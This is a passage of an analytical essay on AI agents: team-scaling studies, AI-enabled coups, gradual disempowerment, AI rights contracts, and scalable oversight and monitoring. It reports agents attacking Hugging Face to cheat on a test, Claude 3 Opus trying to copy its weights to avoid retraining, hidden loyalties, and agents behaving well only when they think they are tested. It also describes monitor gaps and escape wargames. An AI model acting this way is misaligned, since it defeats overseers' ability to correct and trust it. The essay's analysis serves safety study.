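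Another objection is that agents will gradually get better at coordinating, so people would see power becoming more concentrated and could respond long before a large group of agents acted as one. This is probably true of progress from one generation of models to the next, but a particular group can organise itself much faster. In July 2026, hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within days of the first message on their board.

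### Merging weights

Averaging the weights of two models combines their skills but doesn't settle a conflict between goals. Suppose two models are trained from the same parent, and one of the parent's weights is 0.50. Training on computer code raises that weight to 0.58 in one model, and training on French lowers it to 0.46 in the other. The average is 0.52, which is the parent's value plus half of each change. Each skill survives at reduced strength where the two kinds of training altered different weights, but where they pushed the same weight in opposite directions, as in this example, the changes partly cancel out.

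Unrelated models may learn the same skills but store them in different places. If the weights that handle French in one model occupy the positions that handle arithmetic in the other, averaging the two models damages both skills.

Mega-Sundar would need something better, since it is supposed to absorb what thousands of copies have learned without losing what it already knew. Dwarkesh expects it to use written summaries, precise changes to particular weights, and direct exchanges of the models' internal representations. Written summaries are easy to produce now, but the central mind could still read only a limited amount.

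### What happens when researchers add agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In others they debated as equals, reported to a manager, or did both. Single agents and teams had the same tools and total reasoning budget. The table shows the single agent's success rate and the percentage change with the best and worst kinds of team. These changes are relative to the single agent's rate, so the 81% rise in financial analysis was from 35% to 63%.

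| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Work in a command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Using a team had almost no effect on average (−0.3%), but the effect depended heavily on whether the task could be divided. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a video game, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting them. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

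Agents in larger teams also spent more of their effort dealing with one another. A single agent took about 7 turns on average, teams with either a manager or a debate took 26 to 28, and teams with both took 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which total turns grow roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7. It predicts about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten, so turns per agent rise from 11 to 16. They conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for reasoning. But in a test of up to nine agents, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, so the limit varies.

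Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeds more than 45% of the time. This is plausible, because a better agent leaves less for other agents to improve. It is safer to treat this as a rule of thumb than as a law, because the statistical effect behind it weakened in their stricter tests. Teams that debated also did slightly better than single agents on the office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. If the rule holds, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, though people will presumably give those models harder tasks.

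In web research, teams of AI agents with strong workers and a weak manager did better than teams with a strong manager and weak workers, whichever company's models they used. This counts against spending $100 billion on an AI chief executive.

### Later measurements

Research from 2026 mostly suggests that teams of agents gain little from their structure alone. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that when a team and a single agent made the same number of model calls, the team's success rate was only 0.015 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. When the team had two to three times as much computing as the single agent, both had a success rate of 0.739.

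*PACE* (2026) discusses an experiment by Tran and Kiela on questions that require several facts. When each system had only 100 tokens (words or parts of words) for thinking, debating agents beat a single agent by 0.077, but neither could finish its reasoning. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent was ahead by 0.023 to 0.035. Some apparent benefits of using several agents may therefore come from giving the single agent too few tokens to think with.

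More agents can also do worse than fewer. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams running on a single model that improve up to a certain size and then decline. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, as we would expect if every agent reads what every other agent writes, since four agents form 6 pairs and eight form 28. On logic problems, the accuracy of one fairly old model, Llama-3.1-70B, fell by 27% between one agent and eight. Repetition and contradiction weakened the chains of reasoning. On factual recall tasks, accuracy also fell at first, but larger teams sometimes recovered part of the loss.

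In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the engineer Fred Brooks warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tests a similar idea on teams of coding agents. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams because of coordination. This measures token use rather than quality, so a larger team might still be worthwhile for an urgent job.

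The most direct evidence on shared interests comes from *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), in which agents could help one another without giving anything up. When the researchers doubled the number of agents from 10 to 20, efficiency fell from 44.6% to 18.4% in a group running on OpenAI's o3, and from 95.1% to 30.3% with GPT-5-mini. The total output of the more competent models generally rose, but each agent contributed less. The researchers attribute this to planning being harder for each agent in a larger group. This supports Shah's reply to Wei Dai, since the groups were still hard to coordinate even though helping required no sacrifice.

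Structure can help a great deal when a task divides into parts that agents can solve separately. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. The system splits each proof into smaller goals for different agents and lets them share their progress. Giving one copy of this system more computing was better than starting a second, independent copy until the first had made about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that worked in sequence, that point came at about 22 calls.

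These experiments measure how many agents should share one job, often fewer than ten, rather than how large an AI firm could become. A human firm with 100,000 employees divides them among many jobs. Similarly, an AI company that answered a million customers' questions could run a million instances that never needed to communicate with one another. Its size would become a problem only where the jobs depended on each other, as when a change to a product alters what every support agent should say. Xian and colleagues suggest judging each extra agent by whether it adds more than it costs. When jobs are separate, extra agents may continue to pass that test even in a very large firm.

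### From the owners to the central mind

A company could solve its internal problems and still serve its owners badly. Dwarkesh expects loyalty to become a worse problem between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who would know as little as they do now. In the layer calculation, the owners' instructions to the central mind are one more hand-over. If only 60% of what the owners want reaches the central mind, and each of the next six hand-overs is 99% accurate, 56% reaches the bottom layer. Perfect communication among the agents would raise this only to 60%, but it would also let the firm grow much larger.

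Some ways of making large firms of agents more efficient would also make them harder for their owners to follow. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents could avoid much of the overhead of messages by sharing their internal states directly, as Dwarkesh imagines. People can read an email between two agents, but at present they can't read an exchange of internal states. Dwarkesh also sees a possible advantage in messages made of separate tokens, because an agent has to compress what it knows into something useful to write them. Being able to check what agents tell one another would give owners another reason to insist on messages in ordinary language, even if these made the firm slower.

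## Does a government's need for willing people still limit its power when AI does the work?

The owners of a firm run by AI agents can ask a court to help them control it, but no outside court can force a government to obey in that way. Even a dictatorship is restrained partly by its need for many people to carry out its orders.

David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", because the governed always outnumber them and are therefore stronger. Hume wrote that a sultan of Egypt could drive ordinary subjects about like animals, but still had to persuade the Mamluks, the soldiers he relied on to do it.

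Thomas Hobbes described a second restraint in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people are roughly equal in strength, because the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. Even a tyrant is vulnerable while asleep, and so has some reason to keep the peace. Death is a third restraint, because every ruler's power eventually passes to someone who may want different things.

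AI agents could weaken all of these restraints. They can do an official's work without sharing the public's opinions, attacking one machine does not destroy an agent that has backups, and a model's weights do not age.

### A hundred officials and a hundred copies

In August 1991, opponents of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms tried to take over the Soviet Union. They wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

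Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. If one refusal is enough to stop the order, it will almost certainly fail, even though each official is very likely to obey.

Now suppose 100 copies of one model replace the officials, and there is a 10% chance that training has disposed the model to refuse. The copies share the same disposition, so either all refuse or none do, and the order has a 90% chance of success.

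This comparison assumes that a single refusal is enough to stop the order. One refusal may be enough if the person holds a password or tells a newspaper, but a ruler can often work around a few objectors. If any 80 of the 100 officials are enough to carry out the order, it fails only when more than 20 refuse. With independent officials, that happens about once in 1,200 cases, while the copies still block the order one time in ten. Copies therefore protect the public better than independent officials when stopping an order takes many refusals, but worse when one is enough. Real officials aren't fully independent either, since a few refusals can give others the courage to join them.

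Training can also make refusal much more likely than it is among people. If a developer could be 99% sure that its model would refuse an unlawful order, the order would succeed only 1% of the time, and a ruler couldn't get round this by looking for a more obedient copy. Military academies can't be that sure of their graduates. But anyone who controls the weights can try to train the refusal out, and if they succeed, every copy changes.

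Random refusals provide almost no protection. If each instance refuses 10% of the time, the ruler can delete the ones that refuse and start others, which will remember nothing. A ruler with private access to a model could also try a thousand wordings of the order. Plotters can't safely sound out army officers this way, because any of them might report the plot. An agent's refusal therefore provides much more protection if the agent can also alert someone the ruler doesn't control.

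Experience so far suggests that agents won't do this unless developers train them to. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 alerted a human, but that is only indirect evidence because they were trying to cheat on a test rather than obeying a government.

### Coups with few human accomplices

The need for accomplices has protected many countries from coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and experts whom a plotter would otherwise have to persuade. They worry about plots by heads of government and by leaders of AI companies.

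Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace officials with AI systems openly loyal to the head of state instead of the law. A developer might train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or carry out cyberattacks. They recommend training models to refuse to give such help, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and making sure no small group has sole access to the most powerful systems.

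A plotter who replaces people with AI systems still depends on those systems. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. The AI might then keep the power for itself. The Mamluks did something similar in 1250, when they overthrew the dynasty that had bought them as slaves and trained them as soldiers.

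This objection might deter a cautious plotter, but it makes the public safer only if the plotter doubts the AI's loyalty enough not to try. Otherwise, the plotter rules if the AI is loyal, and the AI rules if it isn't.

A more practical obstacle is that AI agents mostly work on computers, so a coup in 2026 would still need people to guard a television station or arrest a prime minister. This gives less protection against a ruler already in office, whose orders soldiers are used to obeying. The ruler could use agents for the tasks officials are most likely to refuse, such as compiling lists of opponents or falsifying records, and give soldiers orders that look routine.

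### Losing influence without a coup

A government could also stop needing people without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens fairly well largely because they need those citizens' taxes, labour and military service. A state that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later.

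States that live on oil money, which political scientists call rentier states, depend less on willing people. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing anyone else much, and they tend to be less responsive to their citizens. About 60% of US GDP currently pays for labour. If AI did most of the work, governments would tax AI companies' profits instead of wages, and many more countries might come to resemble oil states.

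Suppose closing some critical newspapers is worth 3 to a government that collects 100 in tax. Closing them would drive skilled people abroad and reduce the tax that people pay by a tenth. If people pay 80 of the 100, the government loses 8, so it leaves the newspapers alone. If people pay 10 and AI companies pay 90, a government with the same motives loses only 1, so it closes them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push countries toward replacing human officials and soldiers with AI, because a state that insists on humans may fall behind one that doesn't. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to influence politics. In the milder outcome, people are richer than today and still vote, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. In the worst outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people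 struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in the 1960s, and it has remained one. Elections give people influence even when the government doesn't depend on their taxes. But a defeated government leaves office partly because its officials and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed. AI might replace those officials and soldiers, which Norway's oil did not do.

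Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. In their account, all the feedback makes the problem worse, but people who lose out to a technology have often organised against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

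Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced. He also doubts the result would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party has more control over how companies use AI. If he is right, the future is less predictable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and some countries could avoid disempowerment.

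But protest may lose its force when people need it most. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička acknowledges that even widespread machine-breaking had little lasting effect, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could let a government prevent unrest. Jedlička's objection is much stronger while AI has taken only some jobs and governments still depend on people for the rest.

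### Institutions whose rulers don't die

Even a very successful dictator can't control what happens after their death. Suppose each ruler governs for 25 years, and there is an 80% chance that the next one keeps the main policies. After eight successions, or 200 years, the chance that the policies have survived is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If one AI system applied the policies for the whole period, succession would no longer cause them to change.

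*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines how long such an arrangement could last. An institution could store a detailed record of its founders' values, keep many copies of the AI systems that interpret it, and compare the copies regularly to find and correct errors. The paper concludes that such an institution could plausibly pursue the same aims for millions of years if it were strong enough to resist any outside threat.

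That condition is demanding, because most governments have rivals. Values written down today would also have to cover circumstances nobody has imagined, so even a perfect copy of the original AI system might apply them in ways the founders would hate. Comparing copies wouldn't reveal this, since they would all make the same mistake. Such mistakes would limit the founders' control, but they wouldn't help anyone who had to live under the institution.

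A country could also get stuck with an arrangement that nobody chose for the long term. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Britain settled its gauge dispute with an Act of Parliament in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others in the United States. Once the tracks were down, changing them was very expensive. A government that built its tax office, courts and police around one company's model might find it just as hard to switch, and developers could carry some of the model's original dispositions into its successors.

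### Retiring among more capable AIs

Suppose AI systems become far more capable than people and no longer need them. Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law To Values*, compares this situation to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want a country whose people obey the law and respect property. Hanson argues that if AI systems settled their own disputes under the same law that protected people, people could live comfortably on their investments even if the AI systems didn't share their values.

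He defends this further in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, where he suggests that fear of robots with different values comes from our ancestors' fear of strangers. People have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which let them live in peace with others very different from them.

Retirees are safe abroad for several reasons. Local people rely on the same courts, so a judge who let someone take a foreigner's house would worry every other homeowner. Most local people also expect to grow old and want the law to protect them then. And retirees who feel unsafe can usually go home. AI systems don't grow old, and people would have nowhere else to go, so Hanson's argument has to depend on the shared courts.

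*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* argues that theft would seem worthwhile to a powerful AI system if the property were worth more to it, after the cost of taking it, than whatever the owner might produce with it. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to the system, taking it costs 20, and the owner would produce only 10 with it. Theft then looks attractive. But suppose AI systems own property worth 10,000 under the same law, and letting one of them steal from people makes that property 1% less secure. They then lose another 100 in total, so they have a strong reason to prevent the theft.

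The protection depends on the AI systems being unable to make an exception for people. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai answered Hanson that AI systems able to merge their goals wouldn't need shared laws at all. But they might not need to merge. If they could agree to exclude people from the law's protection and trust one another to stop there, their own property would stay secure. The United States made such an exception in the nineteenth century, when it took land from Native American nations while its courts went on protecting the settlers who acquired it.

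AI systems could change the law more easily if they were already writing it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023 and that the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally. He expects AI agents to interpret and enforce laws too, including laws that apply to the agents themselves. For example, an agent might write lenient rules for cryptocurrency so that it could trade online.

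A law could also apply equally to everyone and still ruin people. Kolt imagines AI systems setting a standard of care so high that meeting it would require monitoring an enormous number of risks. An AI company might comply easily, while a human shopkeeper would lose every lawsuit. To be protected, people would therefore need some influence over the law's content, as well as being subject to the same law as AI systems.

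### Contracts with AI systems

People might do better to give AI systems a reason to want the law, as Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They describe a game in which people and a capable AI system with different goals can each attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking might mean shutting the system down or retraining it. The payoffs make this a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is equivalent to defecting.

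Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. People and AI systems could then trade repeatedly, starting with small deals. An attack would mean giving up all the later deals, so both sides would have more to lose from war.

Trade keeps an AI system peaceful only while it is worth more to the system than seizure. Suppose trading with people is worth 3 a year, while seizing everything they own would bring in 2 a year because the system would lose their labour and knowledge. The system then keeps the peace. If new robots halve the value of what people contribute, trade is worth only 1.5 a year and seizure becomes the better choice.

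Trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because the lawyer's time is worth more in court. The principle gives an AI system a reason to trade with people instead of ignoring them, but it doesn't show that trading would be more profitable than taking their land and power stations.

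In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a broader "synthetic social contract". It would make it a crime to delete an AI agent that qualified for protection, and would give the agent ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needed to exist. Sekatskaya argues that people can't permanently control systems that are faster and more intelligent than they are, and that threatening to modify such systems teaches them to pretend to share our values. She thinks AI systems would have much less reason to seize power if they were no longer at risk of being switched off.

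She cites experiments by Greenblatt and others on Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model. In one setting, the model had a chance to copy its weights elsewhere. It tried to do so 35–80% of the time when it had learned about training that would change its values, and 0.5% of the time when it had not. This is evidence that the threat of retraining can provoke resistance in some models, but it is far from showing that control always fails.

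Sekatskaya gives several reasons why AI systems would keep the contract. Attacking people would be risky, other AI systems would help to stop any that tried, and all AI systems depend on people to maintain power grids and supply chains. This dependence matters most to people, because AI systems could police one another under an arrangement that left people out. Yet Sekatskaya accepts that an advanced system might eventually automate all physical work, which would remove the main reason to keep the contract.

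People would also find the contract hard to leave. Sekatskaya wants the agents' property rights to be inalienable, so people couldn't take them back if the agents stopped needing human help. Copying makes this worse, because an agent that made a thousand copies of itself overnight might create a thousand new claims to protection and computing power, and Sekatskaya leaves open how the law should count them. She would extend rights gradually, as each side showed that the other could trust it. That is sensible for rights a court can limit or suspend, such as the right to hold a small amount of money, but much riskier for a right not to be switched off, because people would be giving up their best remedy for misplaced trust.

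### What design can and can't restore

Developers can restore some of the protection that people's refusal gave. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic gives much the same reason as Davidson and colleagues, which is that such power grabs used to need the help of many people, who could refuse.

Kolt hopes that AI agents could treat the law as binding on them, as people do in a healthy legal system according to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. This would be better than relying on penalties, which a ruler could decide not to impose. But it is hard to verify that an agent treats the law this way, since it may obey only when it thinks someone is testing it.

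An agent that refuses unlawful orders also needs a standard of lawfulness that the person giving the orders can't change. Otherwise a ruler could make an order lawful by decree, and the agents would carry it out. A country could require agents to follow its constitution and the rulings of its courts, and to report suspicious orders to the legislature. The legislature and the courts could each keep a digital fingerprint of the model's approved weights, which would reveal whether the government had retrained it. Using models from several developers would make it harder to corrupt them all at once, although they might still misjudge the same orders.

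Keeping a few people in important positions would help too. If an arrest or the use of force needed the approval of ten officials, and each had an independent 10% chance of refusing an unlawful order, the chance that at least one refused would be about 65%. With twenty officials it would be about 88%. But each official would need the power to stop the order, protection from dismissal, and enough time to understand what they were approving.

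Lawmakers could imitate mortality by giving AI systems limited terms. A model that ran part of the government might lose its authority after four years unless an elected parliament renewed it. Occasionally switching models would also show whether the government could still manage without the old one.

Lawmakers would also have to leave some room for disobedience deliberately. Police forces have never had enough staff to catch every offender, so people have been able to break unjust laws and campaign against them. Kolt warns that AI agents could detect and punish even the smallest offences, perhaps before anyone could challenge the law in court. Lawmakers could respond by restricting surveillance and by delaying penalties while a court considers a challenge.

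None of these measures would make a government need its people again. A law that requires twenty human officials creates twenty jobs, but a government that can manage without those officials may be able to repeal it. No rule can make people roughly equal, in Hobbes's sense, to AI systems that are much more capable and have backups in several countries. The best time to introduce such safeguards is therefore while governments still need soldiers, workers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate if a government tries to remove the safeguards.

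## Can people oversee agents that are faster and more capable than they are?

An official can stop an unlawful order only if they understand what they are approving. The same is true of anyone who oversees AI agents, which may work faster than any official can read. People often find it reassuring that laypeople already oversee experts. Boards direct managers who know the business much better than they do, patients decide whether a surgeon may operate, and voters dismiss governments that employ thousands of specialists.

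When a surgeon recommends a new hip, the gap in ability between surgeon and patient is limited. The surgeon knows far more about hips but can explain the operation in terms the patient can follow. A surgeon at another hospital, who gains nothing from the operation, can give a second opinion. The patient can take weeks to decide, and will know within months of the operation whether walking still hurts. A surgeon can also operate on only a few people a day.

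Lay oversight tends to fail when these conditions are missing. Many bank boards didn't restrain their traders before the 2008 financial crisis. Losses on mortgage securities took years to appear, and the banks that issued the securities paid the agencies that rated them.

AI agents may not meet any of the four conditions. It is already doubtful that AI models can serve as rival experts, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, AI reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticisms 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. Agents' speed gives people less time to react, and as agents become more capable, there may be no limit to the gap between their abilities and ours. Whether people can see the outcomes depends on the task.

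### More decisions than people can read

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent makes 20 decisions an hour, and a person needs two minutes to review a decision. Every hour the agents make 20,000 decisions, which take 40,000 minutes to review, so the company needs about 667 reviewers working at any time. If the agents run day and night and each reviewer works 40 hours a week, the company has to employ 2,800 reviewers.

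The company could check a random 1% of decisions with about 7 reviewers, but they would have only a 1% chance of catching a single harmful decision. Sampling is better at finding repeated harm. If an agent makes 300 harmful decisions, the reviewers have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But on average the agent will have made about 100 by the time they see the first, which is tolerable for minor harms such as rude emails but much less so for serious ones such as deleted databases.

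Anthropic's use of agents is already far larger than this example. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Reviewing each decision for two minutes would take about 200,000 people working full time.

Anthropic uses automatic monitors instead. One screens every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about 1 decision in 47,000. Another examines records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) puts the flagged share at one or two records per thousand, which implies that people look at roughly one record per one or two million.

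The monitor alone checks nearly all of these decisions, and people oversee the monitor. Some of that oversight would take few people. One in 47,000 comes to about 21,000 blocked decisions in the month, and four people could review all of them at two minutes each. The harmful decisions that the monitor let through are a bigger worry, and we can't tell from these figures how many there were. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies measure how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often they flag something, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A monitor could do well on all of these measures and still miss many harmful actions, so a company would also need to test it by planting some.

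*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how human review changed at a software company as AI sped up the work. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of code changes they completed. By April 2026 they had roughly met that goal, and AI had written about 90% of the changes. The company's total volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check.

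The typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes a month without comment but still wrote comments on only about three, so careful reviewing didn't double. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. They warn that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools. Still, the typical reviewer there commented on no more changes than before, and reviewers at other companies probably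 don't have much more attention to spare.

AI reviewers may catch some of what tired people miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai service. That is a real gain, because those bugs had got past the existing checks, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them.

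A company can also save its reviewers for the decisions that matter most. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the decisions in the example can't be undone. That is 20 an hour, so ten reviewers could spend half an hour on each. The company would have to set the agents' permissions so that no agent could take these decisions alone, because an agent that classified its own decisions might misclassify some. Even then, the reviewers would miss harm that built up through thousands of small, reversible decisions.

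### When the overseer is less capable

Giving a reviewer half an hour doesn't help if they can't follow the work. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an encouraging early experiment, in which people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did much better on difficult tasks than either the assistant or the people did alone. But an unreliable assistant is easier to deal with than one that works against its overseer.

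*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested models in four games against opponents instructed to defeat them. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge reads two models' arguments for opposite answers and chooses between them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program that another inspects. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from its company, and another plays the company's monitor.

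They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player 400 points below its opponent can expect to win about 1 game in 11. They then estimated how skill on each side of each game rises with general ability. The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points more capable than the overseer.

| Game | Chance of success | Who benefits from greater general ability |
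|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides, the villagers more |
| Debate | 51.7% | Mainly the judge |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides, the attacker more |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Mainly the monitor |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for help from models of intermediate ability. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose the overseer in some game has a 600-point advantage over a system of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill to either side. Against a system 800 points more capable, the overseer is 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. If nested oversight covers the same gap in four steps of 200 points, the overseer at each step is 400 points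 ahead and succeeds 91% of the time. All four steps must succeed, so the overall chance is 0.91⁴, or about 68%.

Nesting helps only when the overseer starts with a large enough advantage. Engels and colleagues found that if the overseen system tends to win the game even against an equally capable overseer, a single step works best, because each extra step adds another chance to fail.

The last column of the table is more encouraging than the percentages. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. People can choose which checks to rely on, and should prefer ones like Debate. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable attackers were mainly better at producing a fault that worked, and their working faults were no harder to notice than those from weaker models.

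The percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues read them off fitted curves, the games are much simpler than real work, and every overseer was a model, so they aren't reliable estimates of how people would do. Models have also improved a great deal since. The results do show that it matters whether the gap is bounded, and that the gap an overseer can tolerate depends heavily on the task.

Researchers have since looked for methods with guarantees. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines ways of making an agent act conservatively with conformal methods, which use past cases to set a threshold that should keep errors below a chosen rate. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble the past ones, which is hard to establish for an agent more capable than any before it.

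The gap may also grow faster than people can adapt to it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR analysed Anthropic's internal data up to late October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's staff disagreed on some points. If the estimate is right, an oversight method that models would once have outgrown in a year may now last about six months. Overseers can use better AI too, which should make up part of the difference.

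### Judging an agent by listening to it

Overseers who can't follow the work often ask for an explanation instead. A director who asks why the company should buy a rival learns something from the answer, because a bad plan is usually harder to defend convincingly than a good one.

Suppose that 1 in 10 of an agent's proposals is harmful, and the overseer approves a proposal whenever the agent's explanation is convincing. Good proposals convince the overseer 90% of the time and harmful ones 30% of the time. The overseer then rejects most of the harmful proposals, and about 3.6% of the proposals it approves are harmful. Now suppose the agent becomes more persuasive, and its harmful proposals also convince the overseer 90% of the time. Then 10% of approved proposals are harmful, the same as if the overseer had approved proposals at random. The overseer may not notice the change, since every proposal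 it approves still has a convincing explanation.

AI systems are already very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation about it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than that. The gap narrowed but did not close after 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

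AI's advantage came from how much it could write. The debaters took 95 seconds to write about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners' sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones.

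AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. When participants could donate some of a £1 bonus, a conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and a conversation with AI raised it by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an overseer who approves a payment at the end of the conversation decides before the effect has had time to fade.

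Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk to people who audit AI systems, but they didn't test it. Their participants took paid surveys about political questions and had no records to consult. An auditor who can check the accounts should be harder to mislead, at least on matters the accounts cover.

The experiment also suggests limiting how much an agent can write to its overseer and how quickly. A short message may leave out something important, but the overseer can ask for more and has time to check each claim. Kostakos (2026) goes further in *Ignore the Writing*, arguing that reviewers of scientific papers should mostly ignore the writing. Reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thought and months of effort, but AI now produces competent prose on demand. The overseer of an AI agent could similarly pay less attention to the agent's explanation and more to evidence the agent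 didn't write, such as a bank statement.

### When checking is easier than doing

An overseer doesn't always have to be as capable as the agent. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633. Dividing by each prime number in turn takes 24 attempts, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 89 × 97 is a correct answer, no matter who found it or how.

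Formally verified proofs do the same for much harder problems. The author writes the proof in a strict language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. If the checker works correctly, people can trust its result even when the author is dishonest or far more capable than any mathematician. People also don't have to check each step themselves, so proof checkers help them oversee agents that work faster than they do. WybeCoder, the proof-writing system mentioned earlier, applies the method to software.

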